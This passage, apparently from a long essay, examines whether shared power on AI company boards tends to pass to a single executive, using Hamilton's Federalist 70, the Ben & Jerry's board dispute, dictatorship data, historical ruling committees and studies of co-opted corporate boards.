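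Competition might make a leader more careful about whom he weakens. Mattingly (2022) studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese military and concluded that leaders appoint more politically loyal officers, and fewer with combat experience, when they worry more about threats at home than abroad. By analogy, an AI company with strong rivals needs able people, but this protects its research managers better than its directors, since a chief executive can hire excellent engineers and still fill the board with friends.

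Founders can also put the conditions beyond the leader's control. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, accepts much of the objection that legislatures, courts and senates cannot easily restrain a dictator because they respond to whoever appoints them. Her solution is for the dictator to let a political party choose who fills senior posts. He gives up some control over his subordinates, but ambitious people can then expect a share of power for years to come, so they have less reason to plot against him.

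This moves the problem to the party, whose independence now matters more than the council's. China's Communist Party is a sobering example. One study that Egorov and Sonin cite found that after Mao's death the party avoided promoting loyal but incompetent people by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within. Another found that nepotism still played a major part in promotions at the top. More recently, they write, the government has eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power. The party had no independent court that could have enforced those restrictions against him, whereas a company's appointing body usually has one, as long as the restrictions stay in the charter.

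## The view that one strong executive is better than a divided body

People who think shared power works badly care less about whether it can last. They see a shift to one capable leader as an improvement, or at least as the lesser danger, and worry more about boards that obstruct or dismiss good executives.

### Hamilton's case against councils

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument in *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay of March 1788 defending the proposed American constitution. Many people then wanted a council to share the executive's power, or at least to approve his decisions. Hamilton replied that one person acts with more speed, secrecy and decision than a group, and that these qualities diminish with every added member. He argued that colleagues of equal rank become rivals, that some oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and that those who spoke against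 it at the start then feel bound in honour to see it fail.

He accepted such quarrels in a legislature, where they slow down bad laws and make members think, but he saw no benefit from them in an executive, least of all in wartime.

Hamilton wrote that one of the weightiest objections to a plural executive was that it hides who is at fault. New York's governor shared only one power with a council, the power to appoint officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and voters could not tell whom to punish. Weber later made the same complaint about shared responsibility. Hamilton also thought a small council was more dangerous than a single ruler, whom people watch closely. He argued that a council of six to twelve is small enough for "an artful leader" to unite, and that this leader then has the influence of all its members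 and attracts less suspicion than he would alone.

If Hamilton is right, a board that has yielded to a dominant executive is worse than open one-man rule, because the board makes his power look respectable. A columnist whose opinion piece NDTV republished in November 2026 has a similar worry about Anthropic. The columnist argues that its seven founders, who look like a check on one another, could be as risky as one man who is sure he is right if they share convictions. Former employees had told the columnist that colleagues found it hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk.

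Hamilton admitted that history offered him little guidance, and he relied mostly on reasoning. He argued mainly against an executive made up of several people, which AI companies don't have. Their boards supervise a single chief executive, so they are more like the legislature he described. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has a veto, is closer to what he opposed. But he allowed that his objections applied with less force to a council whose only role is to give or refuse consent. A decision to release a dangerous model also resembles the passing of a law in that delay often does more good than harm.

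### Leaders as stewards

Economists who study boards usually assume that an unsupervised executive will serve himself at the shareholders' expense. Lex Donaldson and James Davis challenged this in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991). They argued that many executives identify with the company and want to do the job well, so closely supervising them wastes effort and blurs authority, and that the chief executive should also chair the board.

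They tested this by comparing shareholder returns at companies where one person was both chair and chief executive with returns at companies where two people held the posts. The results gave no support to separating the posts and some support to combining them. This comparison cannot easily establish cause, because a board may give the chair to a chief executive who has already done well, as one would expect from Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model. The theory also gives a board little help in recognising a steward before it hands over power, since people who want power for its own sake are likely to describe themselves as stewards too.

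Anthropic's prospectus describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. The argument for founder control is that outside shareholders can sell their shares at any time and tend to want profits soon. A founder with most of the votes can refuse a takeover bid or pay for research that will not earn anything for a decade. He could also hold back a profitable model that he considers unsafe, and investors could not replace him for it.

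Founder control does not always protect a company's original aims. Mark Zuckerberg has the votes to ignore Meta's investors, but in the view of the columnist NDTV republished, the company responded to market pressure for growth after its listing by finding new ways to keep users scrolling, which it called "connecting people". More generally, a founder who cannot lose a vote may still care about the share price because he wants to be richer, his employees hold shares, or he wants to pay for acquisitions with stock.

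### Ben & Jerry's and the problem of unaccountable guardians

Some people support a strong executive mainly because they distrust divided bodies. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, is the best-known critic of the bodies that OpenAI and Anthropic have placed above their investors. He presented his objection in a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, "OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits", and gives the full argument in a paper with Idan Reiter.

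Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, discuss "self-appointed mission guardians", people whom investors did not choose but who can override them for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, since the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting humanity when nobody can measure that benefit. Guardians may therefore harm investors and set back their own cause.

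The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of eleven and filled two of the seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled money and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

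For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private. By the board's account, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then, in July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee that it would not renew his licence. Israeli law did not let him sell in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had a line added to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. The directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

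At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and several lawsuits followed. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by transferring to him everything he needed to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors' effort to stop the sales had led to a deal that let them continue indefinitely. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. That December Ben & Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and set term limits, and most of the independent directors left around that time. In August 2026 Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, found through a search firm.

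The case is stronger on the harm to the directors' own cause than on the harm to investors, which is harder to measure. Unilever lost almost $10bn in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results. Its chief executive resigned in 2022, after a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor on the board. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

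Others blame the owner. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that arrangements like this one fail because they leave a company with a social purpose exposed to an unchecked parent with different motives. In their 2022 lawsuit, the directors accused Unilever of making statements in the company's name that the directors had rejected, withholding money meant for charities and refusing to pay the directors. Unilever contested the suit, and the two sides settled.

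Each reading fits the division of powers. The directors could choose their colleagues and veto a licence, but they did not appoint the chief executive or control the website or the bank account. The two authorities issued contradictory statements on the same day, a result Hamilton would have recognised. He would probably have reduced the board's powers. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, would increase them. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that overseers need binding decisions, control over their own membership and money that the company cannot withdraw. The Ben & Jerry's directors controlled their membership but had no such money, so their defeat does not show whether guardians need less power or more.

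Fried and Reiter find only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman as the other failure. They think Anthropic is safer for investors because a supermajority of stockholders can end its Trust. They do not claim that such guardians always fail.

Their argument supports investors more than it supports chief executives. A founder who holds most of the votes also appoints himself, and investors cannot replace him either. But he usually owns a large part of the company, so he loses money when he makes mistakes. Fried and Reiter make this point about Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who controlled Ben & Jerry's before the sale and were its largest shareholders. The founders had reason to back an unprofitable cause only if it was worth more to them than their share of the lost profit.

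This restraint weakens as the founder's stake shrinks. Suppose a project would cost the company $100m and give the founder personal satisfaction he values at $15m. With 20% of the shares he would lose $20m, so he refuses. With 10% he would lose $10m, so he goes ahead. With 2% he would approve any project that gave him the same satisfaction and cost the company less than $750m. Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, based on the share counts in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of that, but would keep their 50.1% of general votes. With a smaller stake, they would lose less of their own money when the company gives up profit for safety, but also when it spends money on a bad idea.

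### How powerful executives and founders perform

Stock-market evidence gives the view some support, at least over short periods. Dual-class technology companies, which have super-voting shares, have beaten comparable stocks since 1980 by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, according to figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, in Lichtenberg's article. Single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares.

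Founders of exceptional companies can demand extra votes that founders of ordinary ones cannot, so the votes may not have caused the returns. Three years is also a short period. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed companies for longer in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). They found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones at listing, but that this advantage faded over time. One plausible reason is that a founder's insight matters most when the company is young, but the founder keeps the same votes after the market has changed.

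Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) that share returns varied more at companies whose chief executives had more power. They judged power by signs such as having founded the company, being the only executive on the board, and holding the titles of chair and president as well as chief executive. Their explanation is that other executives and directors force a weaker chief executive to compromise, which removes some of the best decisions along with some of the worst.

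### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies can tolerate this variation because gains from companies with brilliant autocrats can offset losses from those with foolish ones. That reasoning fails when one bad result does irreparable damage, as the release of a sufficiently dangerous AI model might.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the spread in decision quality can matter. Suppose the quality of big decisions follows a bell curve, with the same average under a board that forces compromise and under a dominant executive. A disaster happens when a decision falls at least three points below the average. If the standard deviation is 1 point under the board and 1.5 under the executive, the chance of disaster per decision is about 0.13% under the board and 2.3% under the executive, or 17 times as high. Over thirty decisions, the chance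 of at least one disaster is about 4% under the board and 50% under the executive. The exact figures depend on the shape of the curve, but a wider spread has a similar effect for any threshold far below the average.

Hamilton's best reply is that slowness can also be fatal. If a model is already causing harm, a company needs someone who can shut it down within the hour, without waiting for a quorum. But that person does not also need the power to release a model alone. A company could let any one of several people halt a model and still require several to agree before releasing it.

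### Who can remove the executive

Hamilton listed dependence on the people and responsibility among the things that keep a republic safe, and he wanted blame to be clear partly so that the public could remove an official who deserved it. Clear blame achieves much less when nobody has the power to remove the executive, or when, as at SpaceX, the executive holds that power himself.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, gave a version of this reply in an interview with *The Verge* in November 2026, saying that accountability requires someone who can remove the executive. This is compatible with most of Hamilton's argument. A board that leaves the chief executive in sole charge of the business but keeps the right to dismiss him would preserve the speed and clear responsibility that Hamilton valued.

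Dismissal, however, comes after the mistake. The threat of it may discourage a chief executive from taking risks he knows are reckless, but it won't restrain one who believes a dangerous model is safe. For irreversible decisions, a board also needs a veto beforehand, and has to accept some of the delay that Hamilton complained about.

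## How often governments run by committee have come under one leader

Hamilton had little historical evidence when he warned against councils. Political scientists have since compiled yearly data on dictatorships from 1946 onwards, which help show whether shared power lasts. Many dictatorships begin under a group, such as a party committee or a circle of officers, that has no court to protect it from its leader. If shared power usually ends with one person in control, that pattern should appear in these dictatorships.

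### Measuring a ruler's personal power

*Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), estimates how much power each dictator in 280 regimes held personally in each year up to 2010. For every year, researchers answered eight questions about the ruler. Four are about force: whether he personally controls the security police, has created his own paramilitary force, promotes officers for loyalty, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. The other four are about party and government: whether he controls appointments to high office, has founded a new party to support him, chooses the members of the ruling party's executive committee, and gets that committee's approval for whatever he wants.

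A statistical model combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1. It weights each question according to how much power rulers usually have by the time the answer is yes and how sharply the question separates strong rulers from weak ones.

The question about the committee's approval is the closest to what people ask about company boards, and the hardest to answer. The researchers treated reports of disagreement in the press or in histories as a sign that a committee still had influence, and the absence of such reports as a sign that it had none. A committee that argued in secret and won would therefore look powerless, which probably makes some secretive regimes seem more dominated by one leader than they were.

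Most new dictators start with low scores for personal power. On average, the first leader of a new regime gains about 0.15 points in his first three years, while later leaders of the same regime gain less than half as much. The gap remains when Geddes and colleagues look only at how each ruler's own score changes, with first leaders gaining almost 0.09 points and later ones less than 0.02. They suggest that a first leader's colleagues are new to this kind of bargaining and take time to see what his early decrees and appointments will lead to, while later colleagues have watched it happen before.

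Of the 312 rulers who lasted more than three years, 28% had made large gains by the end of the third year, and they gained about 0.06 points more between years four and ten. Rulers who had gained nothing early on did not catch up. This fits Svolik's model, in which each successful step makes the next one easier. It fits less well with Michels's steady drift towards rule by a few, which should eventually reach the slow starters too.

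Among first leaders who survived three years, those with high early scores stayed in office for 14.7 years on average and those with low scores for 7.8. Personal power may have kept the high scorers in office, or something else, such as oil money or a foreign protector, may have both kept them secure and made it easy for them to take power.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* uses the same data to trace what 466 dictators did and in what order. Of the 166 whose first move in civilian government was to appoint people for their loyalty, 83% did so in their first year. Few dictators began by purging the army, and the seven who began with nothing but a purge lasted under four years on average.

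Only 93 of the 466 rulers, or one in five, took none of the eight steps. But among 287 rulers who took a first step to control the armed forces, 196 never took a second. These rulers held office for less than seven years on average, so some may have run out of time.

The figures show how common attempts to gain personal power are. They do not give the share of governing committees that ended under one ruler, because nobody has set the score at which a ruler counts as dominant, and because some of the 466 rulers, such as monarchs, never shared power with a committee.

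### Why some groups hold out

Geddes and colleagues attribute the differences to how united the group was before it took power. A dictator decides how to divide offices and money, and an ally acting alone will accept quite a small share because refusing risks exclusion. The dictator can also promise one ally's job to another. But if the allies act as a bloc, he can't govern without them and has to bargain with all of them at once. In the simplest bargaining models, two sides who need each other equally split the benefits equally.

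The unity of a group that seizes power is hard to observe from outside, so the study used signs that predate the seizure. A party that had already fought elections or a revolution counted as a sign of unity, and 37% of dictators inherited such a party. The study counted an army as divided if a junior officer such as Captain Muammar Gaddafi ended up in charge, because plotters in a disciplined army hand power to a senior officer whom the others will obey. A popular uprising was another sign of division, since a united army would have either put it down or removed the government itself.

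By this reasoning, people who have worked together for years are harder for a leader to divide than people the leader recruited one by one. Anthropic's co-founders, who came from OpenAI, resemble the first group, and most outside directors resemble the second. But Mao Zedong and Kim Il-sung, two of the most extreme personal rulers, rose through disciplined communist parties, so unity at the start lowers the risk without removing it. Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, treats personal rule as a separate dimension from the dominance of a party or an army. A party can rule for decades while the leader's power over it rises and falls.

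Personal rule has also increased in democracies in recent years, according to Frantz and her co-authors in *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies*. They regard a leader who founded his own party as a warning sign.

### How often insiders remove a ruler

Colleagues often remove dictators. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers the 303 rulers mentioned earlier, who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Coups by regime insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

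Insiders account for 68% of irregular exits only. About two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships were irregular, so insiders forced out roughly 45% of the dictators who left office, which is still a large share.

Svolik concludes that a dictator's rise from first among equals to a position where his colleagues cannot remove him is "rare but nevertheless systematic". Rulers who get that far tend to leave office for reasons unrelated to their colleagues. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

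An insider coup shows that the old ruler was vulnerable, but it does not by itself restore shared power. Hafez al-Assad took over Syria in 1970 by ousting rivals within his own party and became far more dominant than they had been. Svolik's count is therefore evidence against the claim that leaders who share power always become secure, but much weaker evidence about whether committees survive such leaders.

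### Seven governing committees

Individual cases show how a committee lost or kept power, which a yearly score cannot. But collapses are remembered more often than survivals. Suppose 100 governments have shared power and 20 of them ended under one ruler. If historians often retell half of the collapses but only a tenth of the survivals, a reader will come across 10 collapses and 8 survivals, and will conclude that more than half of such governments fall. The seven committees below are mostly famous, so their outcomes cannot be used to estimate how often committees come under one leader.

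| Body | Members | How it got its head | Period | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French Directory | 5 | Presidency rotated every three months | 1795–99 | A general from outside took over |
| Soviet Politburo after Lenin | 7 | No formal head; Stalin ran the party's staff | 1924–30 | One member dominated |
| Soviet Politburo after Stalin | 10 at first | Party secretary, whom the Central Committee elected | 1953–64 | Colleagues removed the leader |
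| Soviet Politburo after Khrushchev | About 10 | The same | 1964–82 | One member led among equals |
| China's Politburo Standing Committee | 5 to 9 | General secretary, chosen by party elders and leaders | From the late 1980s | One member dominated from the 2010s |
| Uruguay's National Council of Government | 9 | Presidency rotated yearly within the majority party | 1952–67 | Voters abolished it |
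| Switzerland's Federal Council | 7 | Parliament elects one member for one year | Since 1848 | Still shared |
| Chilean junta | 4 | Army commander, made permanent in 1974 | 1973–90 | Leader dominated the executive but not lawmaking |
| Argentine junta | 3 | The commanders appointed a president | 1976–83 | Four presidents, then collapse |

### France: the general whom a director invited

The French constitution of 1795, written a year after Robespierre's fall, was designed to prevent anyone from repeating his rise. It gave executive power to five directors chosen by the legislature. One director had to leave each year, and the presidency changed hands every three months, so no director had time to build personal power from it.

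The drafters provided no lawful way for the directors and the legislature to settle a serious dispute. The directors could not dissolve the legislature, and the legislature could remove a director only by prosecuting him. In September 1797 three directors settled such a dispute by bringing troops into Paris. They drove out their two colleagues and cancelled election results across much of the country. The following year the government excluded many newly elected opponents, and in June 1799 the legislature forced several directors from office.

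By then Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, one of the directors, wanted a stronger executive and was looking for a general to help him impose it. His first choice, Joubert, died in battle that August. Napoleon Bonaparte, who at 30 was ten years too young to be a director, helped him seize power in November. Sieyès expected to control the new government, but within weeks Bonaparte was First Consul, with two colleagues who could only advise him.

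The rotation worked, since no director ever dominated the other four. The Directory fell because its members had come to rely on the army to settle their quarrels, and eventually the army's most popular general no longer needed them. The result was rule by one man, but he came from outside the Directory.

### Three successions in the Soviet Union

The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, had to share out power after losing its leader in 1924, 1953 and 1964. The party's written rules changed fairly little between these dates, but the results were quite different.

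When Lenin died in January 1924, Stalin was already general secretary, a post his colleagues considered mostly administrative. It gave him influence over the appointment of provincial officials. These officials largely decided who went to party congresses, the congresses elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected the Politburo. Over several years, this let Stalin shape the body that was supposed to supervise him.

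Lenin had left a letter urging the party to remove Stalin as general secretary. Stalin offered to resign, and by his own later account everyone, including Leon Trotsky, insisted that he stay. A decade earlier, Robert Michels had described leaders of socialist parties using offers to resign as a tactic.

Stalin was one of seven full members of the Politburo in the summer of 1924. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped him isolate Trotsky, whom they considered more dangerous than Stalin. Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky then helped him defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. The other six members had all lost their seats by the end of 1930, and all later died by execution, assassination or suicide.

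In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of juntas, a member of middling strength refuses to help the strongest member expel the weakest, because he foresees that he would be next. Stalin's colleagues did help him expel others, probably because they misjudged who was strongest. Trotsky had commanded the Red Army and was the better-known speaker. Few people took into account the power Stalin had from controlling files and appointments.

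After Stalin died in 1953, his successors arrested Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police, within four months. He was the member best placed to do to them what Stalin had done to others. Nikita Khrushchev then rose to power through his post as head of the party, much as Stalin had. In June 1957 seven of the Presidium's eleven full members voted against him. He insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him, and his allies flew its members to Moscow with the army's help. Many of them owed their jobs to him, and they expelled his main opponents instead.

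The plotters won over the Central Committee before they removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and he did not resist. His colleagues also decided that no one should again be both party leader and prime minister.

Leonid Brezhnev then led the party for 18 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list him as the longest-serving of the 93 dictators who took none of the eight steps. A count of zero seems too low, because he brought in old associates from Dnipropetrovsk, where he had begun his career, and in 1977 he pushed out the head of state and took the title himself. But he mostly left officials in their posts and governed by consensus, so a low score is still more accurate than a high one.

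The three successions fit the finding of Geddes and colleagues that a regime's later leaders gain power more slowly. They also show that a committee can recover from domination by one leader, though the Politburo did so only after Stalin died, more than 22 years after the last of his rivals left it.

### China: a term limit that the party could repeal

China's scores on the index rose and fell within one regime. According to Geddes and colleagues, the leadership was highly collegial after 1949. Mao concentrated a modest amount of power in his own hands in the 1950s, suffered a setback after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and then gained power rapidly during the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s. After his death in 1976 the leadership became unusually collegial again, apart from a short period under Deng Xiaoping.

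Deng wanted to prevent another Mao. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and regular meetings and retirement by about 70 gradually became customary. Deng's own power exceeded his formal offices. He never held the top post in the party or the state, but in 1987 the leadership secretly agreed to consult him on the most important questions. His successors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, each eventually handed over power on a more or less regular timetable.

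Svolik's 2012 book offered contemporary China as an example of regular and institutionalised leadership change. Xi Jinping became general secretary that same year. An anti-corruption campaign soon brought down powerful officials, including Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Standing Committee. The party named Xi its "core" leader in 2016. In March 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to remove the presidential term limit. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, and most observers regarded the other six members of the new Standing Committee as his allies.

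The 2018 vote that removed the term limit on China's presidency took one afternoon and attracted worldwide attention, but it came late in Xi's consolidation of power. The president has few powers of his own, and the two posts that carry real power, leader of the party and chairman of its military commission, had never had a similar limit. Retirement ages were only a custom. The term limit might have given Xi's colleagues a reason to refuse him if they had been able to, but by 2018 they weren't.

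Svolik may still be right that regular meetings help leaders monitor one another, and they probably did so in China for two decades. But collective leadership there did not last, and anyone judging by the rules and the record in 2012 would have been too confident that it would. The index does not show how far power has shifted since then, because its data stop in 2010.

### Uruguay and Switzerland: committees in democracies

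Uruguay tried a divided executive twice. In the first attempt, from 1919, a president controlled foreign affairs, the army and the police, while a council of nine ran most other business. President Gabriel Terra, who had quarrelled with the council over its share of power, used the police to dissolve both the council and the legislature in March 1933.

The second attempt, from 1952, had no separate president. All executive power went to a council of nine, with six seats for the party that won the election and three for the runner-up, and the presidency passed each year between members of the majority. Nobody seized control of this council, and it changed hands peacefully after the 1958 election, which the National Party won for the first time in 93 years. But the economy stagnated, prices rose quickly, and many Uruguayans blamed a government that seemed unable to decide anything. In 1966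 voters chose to return to a single president.

Terra's coup shows the danger of having a council supervise a separate executive who controls the means of force. The council of 1952 avoided this danger but failed because it was slow and hard to hold to account, as Weber and Hamilton would have predicted. Returning to one president did not bring stability. By the end of 1967 the new president had died, and his successor governed largely by emergency measures. A military-backed dictatorship followed in 1973. The economic crisis continued throughout, so it is hard to say how much either form of government contributed to the instability.

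Switzerland's Federal Council, which Uruguayan reformers admired, has lasted since 1848. Its seven members each run a ministry and make major decisions together. Parliament elects them one at a time to four-year terms and cannot dismiss them before their terms end. It also elects one of the seven as president for one year. The president chairs the meetings but has no authority over the other six, and cannot serve two years in a row.

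No member of Switzerland's Federal Council can pack it, because parliament fills every seat. Nor can a member threaten to bring down the government by resigning, since parliament would elect a replacement. Parliament has refused to re-elect a sitting member only four times, most recently in 2007, when it removed Christoph Blocher, the most forceful politician on the council and the leading figure in the country's largest party.

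Other features of Switzerland may matter as much as the council's rules. The cantons keep many powers, voters can overturn laws in referendums, and the main parties share the seats by long custom, so a single member would gain less by dominating the council than a Soviet or Chinese leader would. In both world wars parliament gave the council sweeping emergency powers. The seven members held these powers jointly, but the council was slow to give them up, and in 1949 voters passed an amendment to curb government by urgent decree.

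### Chile and Argentina: the same kind of coup, two kinds of junta

In September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected government. At first they talked of rotating the leadership, but General Augusto Pinochet of the army took the title of president in 1974 and soon controlled the administration and the secret police. By 1978 General Gustavo Leigh of the air force had become Pinochet's most open critic, and that year the other commanders removed him from the junta.

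Chile's military junta remained the country's legislature under Pinochet, according to Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002). The book disputes the common view of the regime as one-man rule, which the publisher's summary calls "grossly inaccurate". Pinochet led the executive, but laws and constitutional changes needed the agreement of all the commanders, so the navy alone could block him. In 1980 the junta adopted a new constitution, which took effect the next year and bound the commanders as well. In 1985 the constitutional court created by that constitution ruled that the planned vote on the next president had to take place under an independent electoral tribunal.

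That vote took place in October 1988. Pinochet was the only candidate, and about 55% of voters rejected him. That night, before any official announcement, the air force commander told reporters that the government had lost. The other commanders would not support emergency powers for Pinochet. An elected president took office in March 1990.

Barros argues that an autocrat may be unable to free himself from rules he has made when several people share the power to change them. The unanimity rule worked because each commander had a force of his own and because the rule applied to the leader's proposals. A high threshold for removing the leader protects him instead, but it is easy to confuse with a unanimity rule because both look like safeguards against hasty decisions.

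The Chilean case is limited as evidence. Pinochet agreed to the vote expecting to win it, and he remained commander of the army until 1998. The commanders used their veto mostly to protect their own position, and it did nothing for the more than 3,000 people whom the regime killed or made to disappear. Still, the junta did refuse Pinochet things he cared about on lawmaking and the succession, though it largely failed to do so on the use of the secret police.

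Argentina's commanders divided power much more evenly after their coup of March 1976. The army, navy and air force shared out the ministries, and the three commanders together stood above the president they appointed. Officers also continued to retire. Jorge Videla, the first president, gave up command of the army in 1978, and later presidents depended on an army they did not always command. Videla's successor, Roberto Viola, lasted less than nine months before the army's new commander, Leopoldo Galtieri, replaced him.

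Galtieri was both president and army commander, as Pinochet was, and in April 1982 he and the other two commanders ordered the invasion of the Falkland Islands. Argentina surrendered in June, and his fellow generals forced him out within days. None of the regime's presidents became secure in power, and the regime ended in 1983.

This government shared power more thoroughly than the other military governments described here, and it was among the worst of them. An official commission documented almost 9,000 disappearances, and human rights organisations put the true figure at about 30,000. Each service ran its own secret prisons, and nobody had clear authority to stop the others. Hamilton's complaint that councils hide responsibility applies fully here. Shared control can prevent irreversible harm only if some members object to the harm and the rules let them veto it.

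### Where a company differs from a government

Companies should be better at keeping power shared than the dictatorships in the data, because courts enforce directors' valid votes and directors who oppose a chief executive risk much less than Bukharin did when he opposed Stalin. But courts also enforce the rights of a chief executive who holds a majority of shareholder votes, which gives that executive legal protection that dictators lacked.

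Shareholders can fill a board's seats from outside, as parliament does for the Swiss Federal Council. This works only if the shareholders are independent of the chief executive. A chief executive who holds most of the votes is in a position closer to that of Xi, whose allies sit on the body that could in theory replace him.

Unlike Soviet officials, employees of AI companies can leave. This limits what an overbearing executive can do to them, but it also strengthens a popular executive's threat to resign, because employees could follow.

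Members of a government usually govern full time. The men around Stalin and Khrushchev ran ministries or provinces, met every week or so, and had their own informants. A company's outside directors meet far less often and rely largely on what the chief executive tells them. A comparison with governments is therefore likely to overstate how much fear contributes to the loss of shared power on company boards, and to understate how much directors' other commitments contribute.

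## Whether boards and other committees lose power to their leaders over time

Listed companies leave much better records than juntas do. American ones must publish the names of their directors and when each joined, so economists have been able to follow thousands of boards for decades. Nobody publishes what directors say to one another, though, so researchers instead study who sits on the board, who chairs it, what the chief executive earns, and whether the chief executive is dismissed for bad results.

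Counts like these can suggest a shift that never happened. Suppose half the directors are independent at a company whose chief executive has served for 20 years, compared with 70% at a company whose chief executive arrived last year. The difference might be read as boards losing a percentage point of independence a year, but the first company may be a family business that has always had many insiders on its board and kept its chief executives for a long time. To show that power has moved, researchers have to follow the same company over time, preferably under the same chief executive.

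### Who picks the new directors

An executive who wants a friendly board can try to influence the committee that nominates directors. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that American companies in the mid-1990s appointed fewer independent outsiders, and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as the company's own lawyer or banker, when the chief executive sat on that committee or the company had no such committee.

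Share prices reacted less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had helped choose that director, which suggests that shareholders had less trust in the director's independence.

This evidence compares companies with one another, so it does not show whether chief executives gain power over time. A company that never set up a nominating committee may be one where the chief executive has always been powerful. Shivdasani and Yermack also noticed that companies had begun to remove chief executives from the selection of directors. The American stock exchanges pushed companies further in this direction after 2002, although chief executives still approve the list of candidates.

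### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is a simple measure of how a board's make-up changes during a chief executive's tenure. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) calculated it for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. The average board had about ten members. Of all directors, 69% were independent and 47% had joined under the current chief executive, including about half of the independent directors.

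Co-option was higher the longer a chief executive had served, but the share of independent directors stayed at around 69%. Checking only whether directors were formally independent would therefore have missed the increase in co-option.

Coles and colleagues then asked whether co-opted directors behave differently. They measured how strongly the chance that a chief executive was forced out responded to the company's share returns, using the rough rule that a departure before the age of 60 was forced. The response was 1.33 on their scale at average co-option, 0.48 when about 79% of directors had joined under the chief executive, and 0.09 when all of them had, so at that point poor returns hardly affected the chance of a forced departure.

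Although co-opted boards respond only weakly to poor results, higher co-option is associated with more forced departures overall in the same regressions. The reason is probably mechanical. At any one company, co-option tends to peak just before a chief executive leaves and drop when a successor arrives, so years in which a chief executive is forced out are usually years of high co-option. The estimates are weaker evidence that co-opted boards protect their chief executives than that they pay less attention to share returns.

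The evidence on pay is similar but less ambiguous. Chief executives with fully co-opted boards earned about 22% more than those whose directors had all joined before the chief executive took office. The share of independent directors explained little about either pay or dismissals. Tenure on its own had no effect on pay, which suggests that co-option was not just a proxy for long service.

In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq moved to require every listed company to have a majority of independent directors, a change that offered something close to an experiment. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who by definition joined after the sitting chief executive took office. A reform that regulators meant to strengthen boards therefore raised co-option. At these companies the estimated effect of co-option on pay was more than three times as large as in the main analysis.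 The results for dismissals were also consistent with the main analysis, but the evidence was much weaker.

Whether a friendly board harms the company is less clear. In the working paper *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024) found that companies hold more cash as co-option rises, and interpreted this as executives serving themselves. According to *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, however, such boards also promote innovation, because executives who do not fear for their jobs are freer to take risks. At an AI company, a friendly board could protect a chief executive who delays a release as well as one who rushes it.

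### Nine decades of boards

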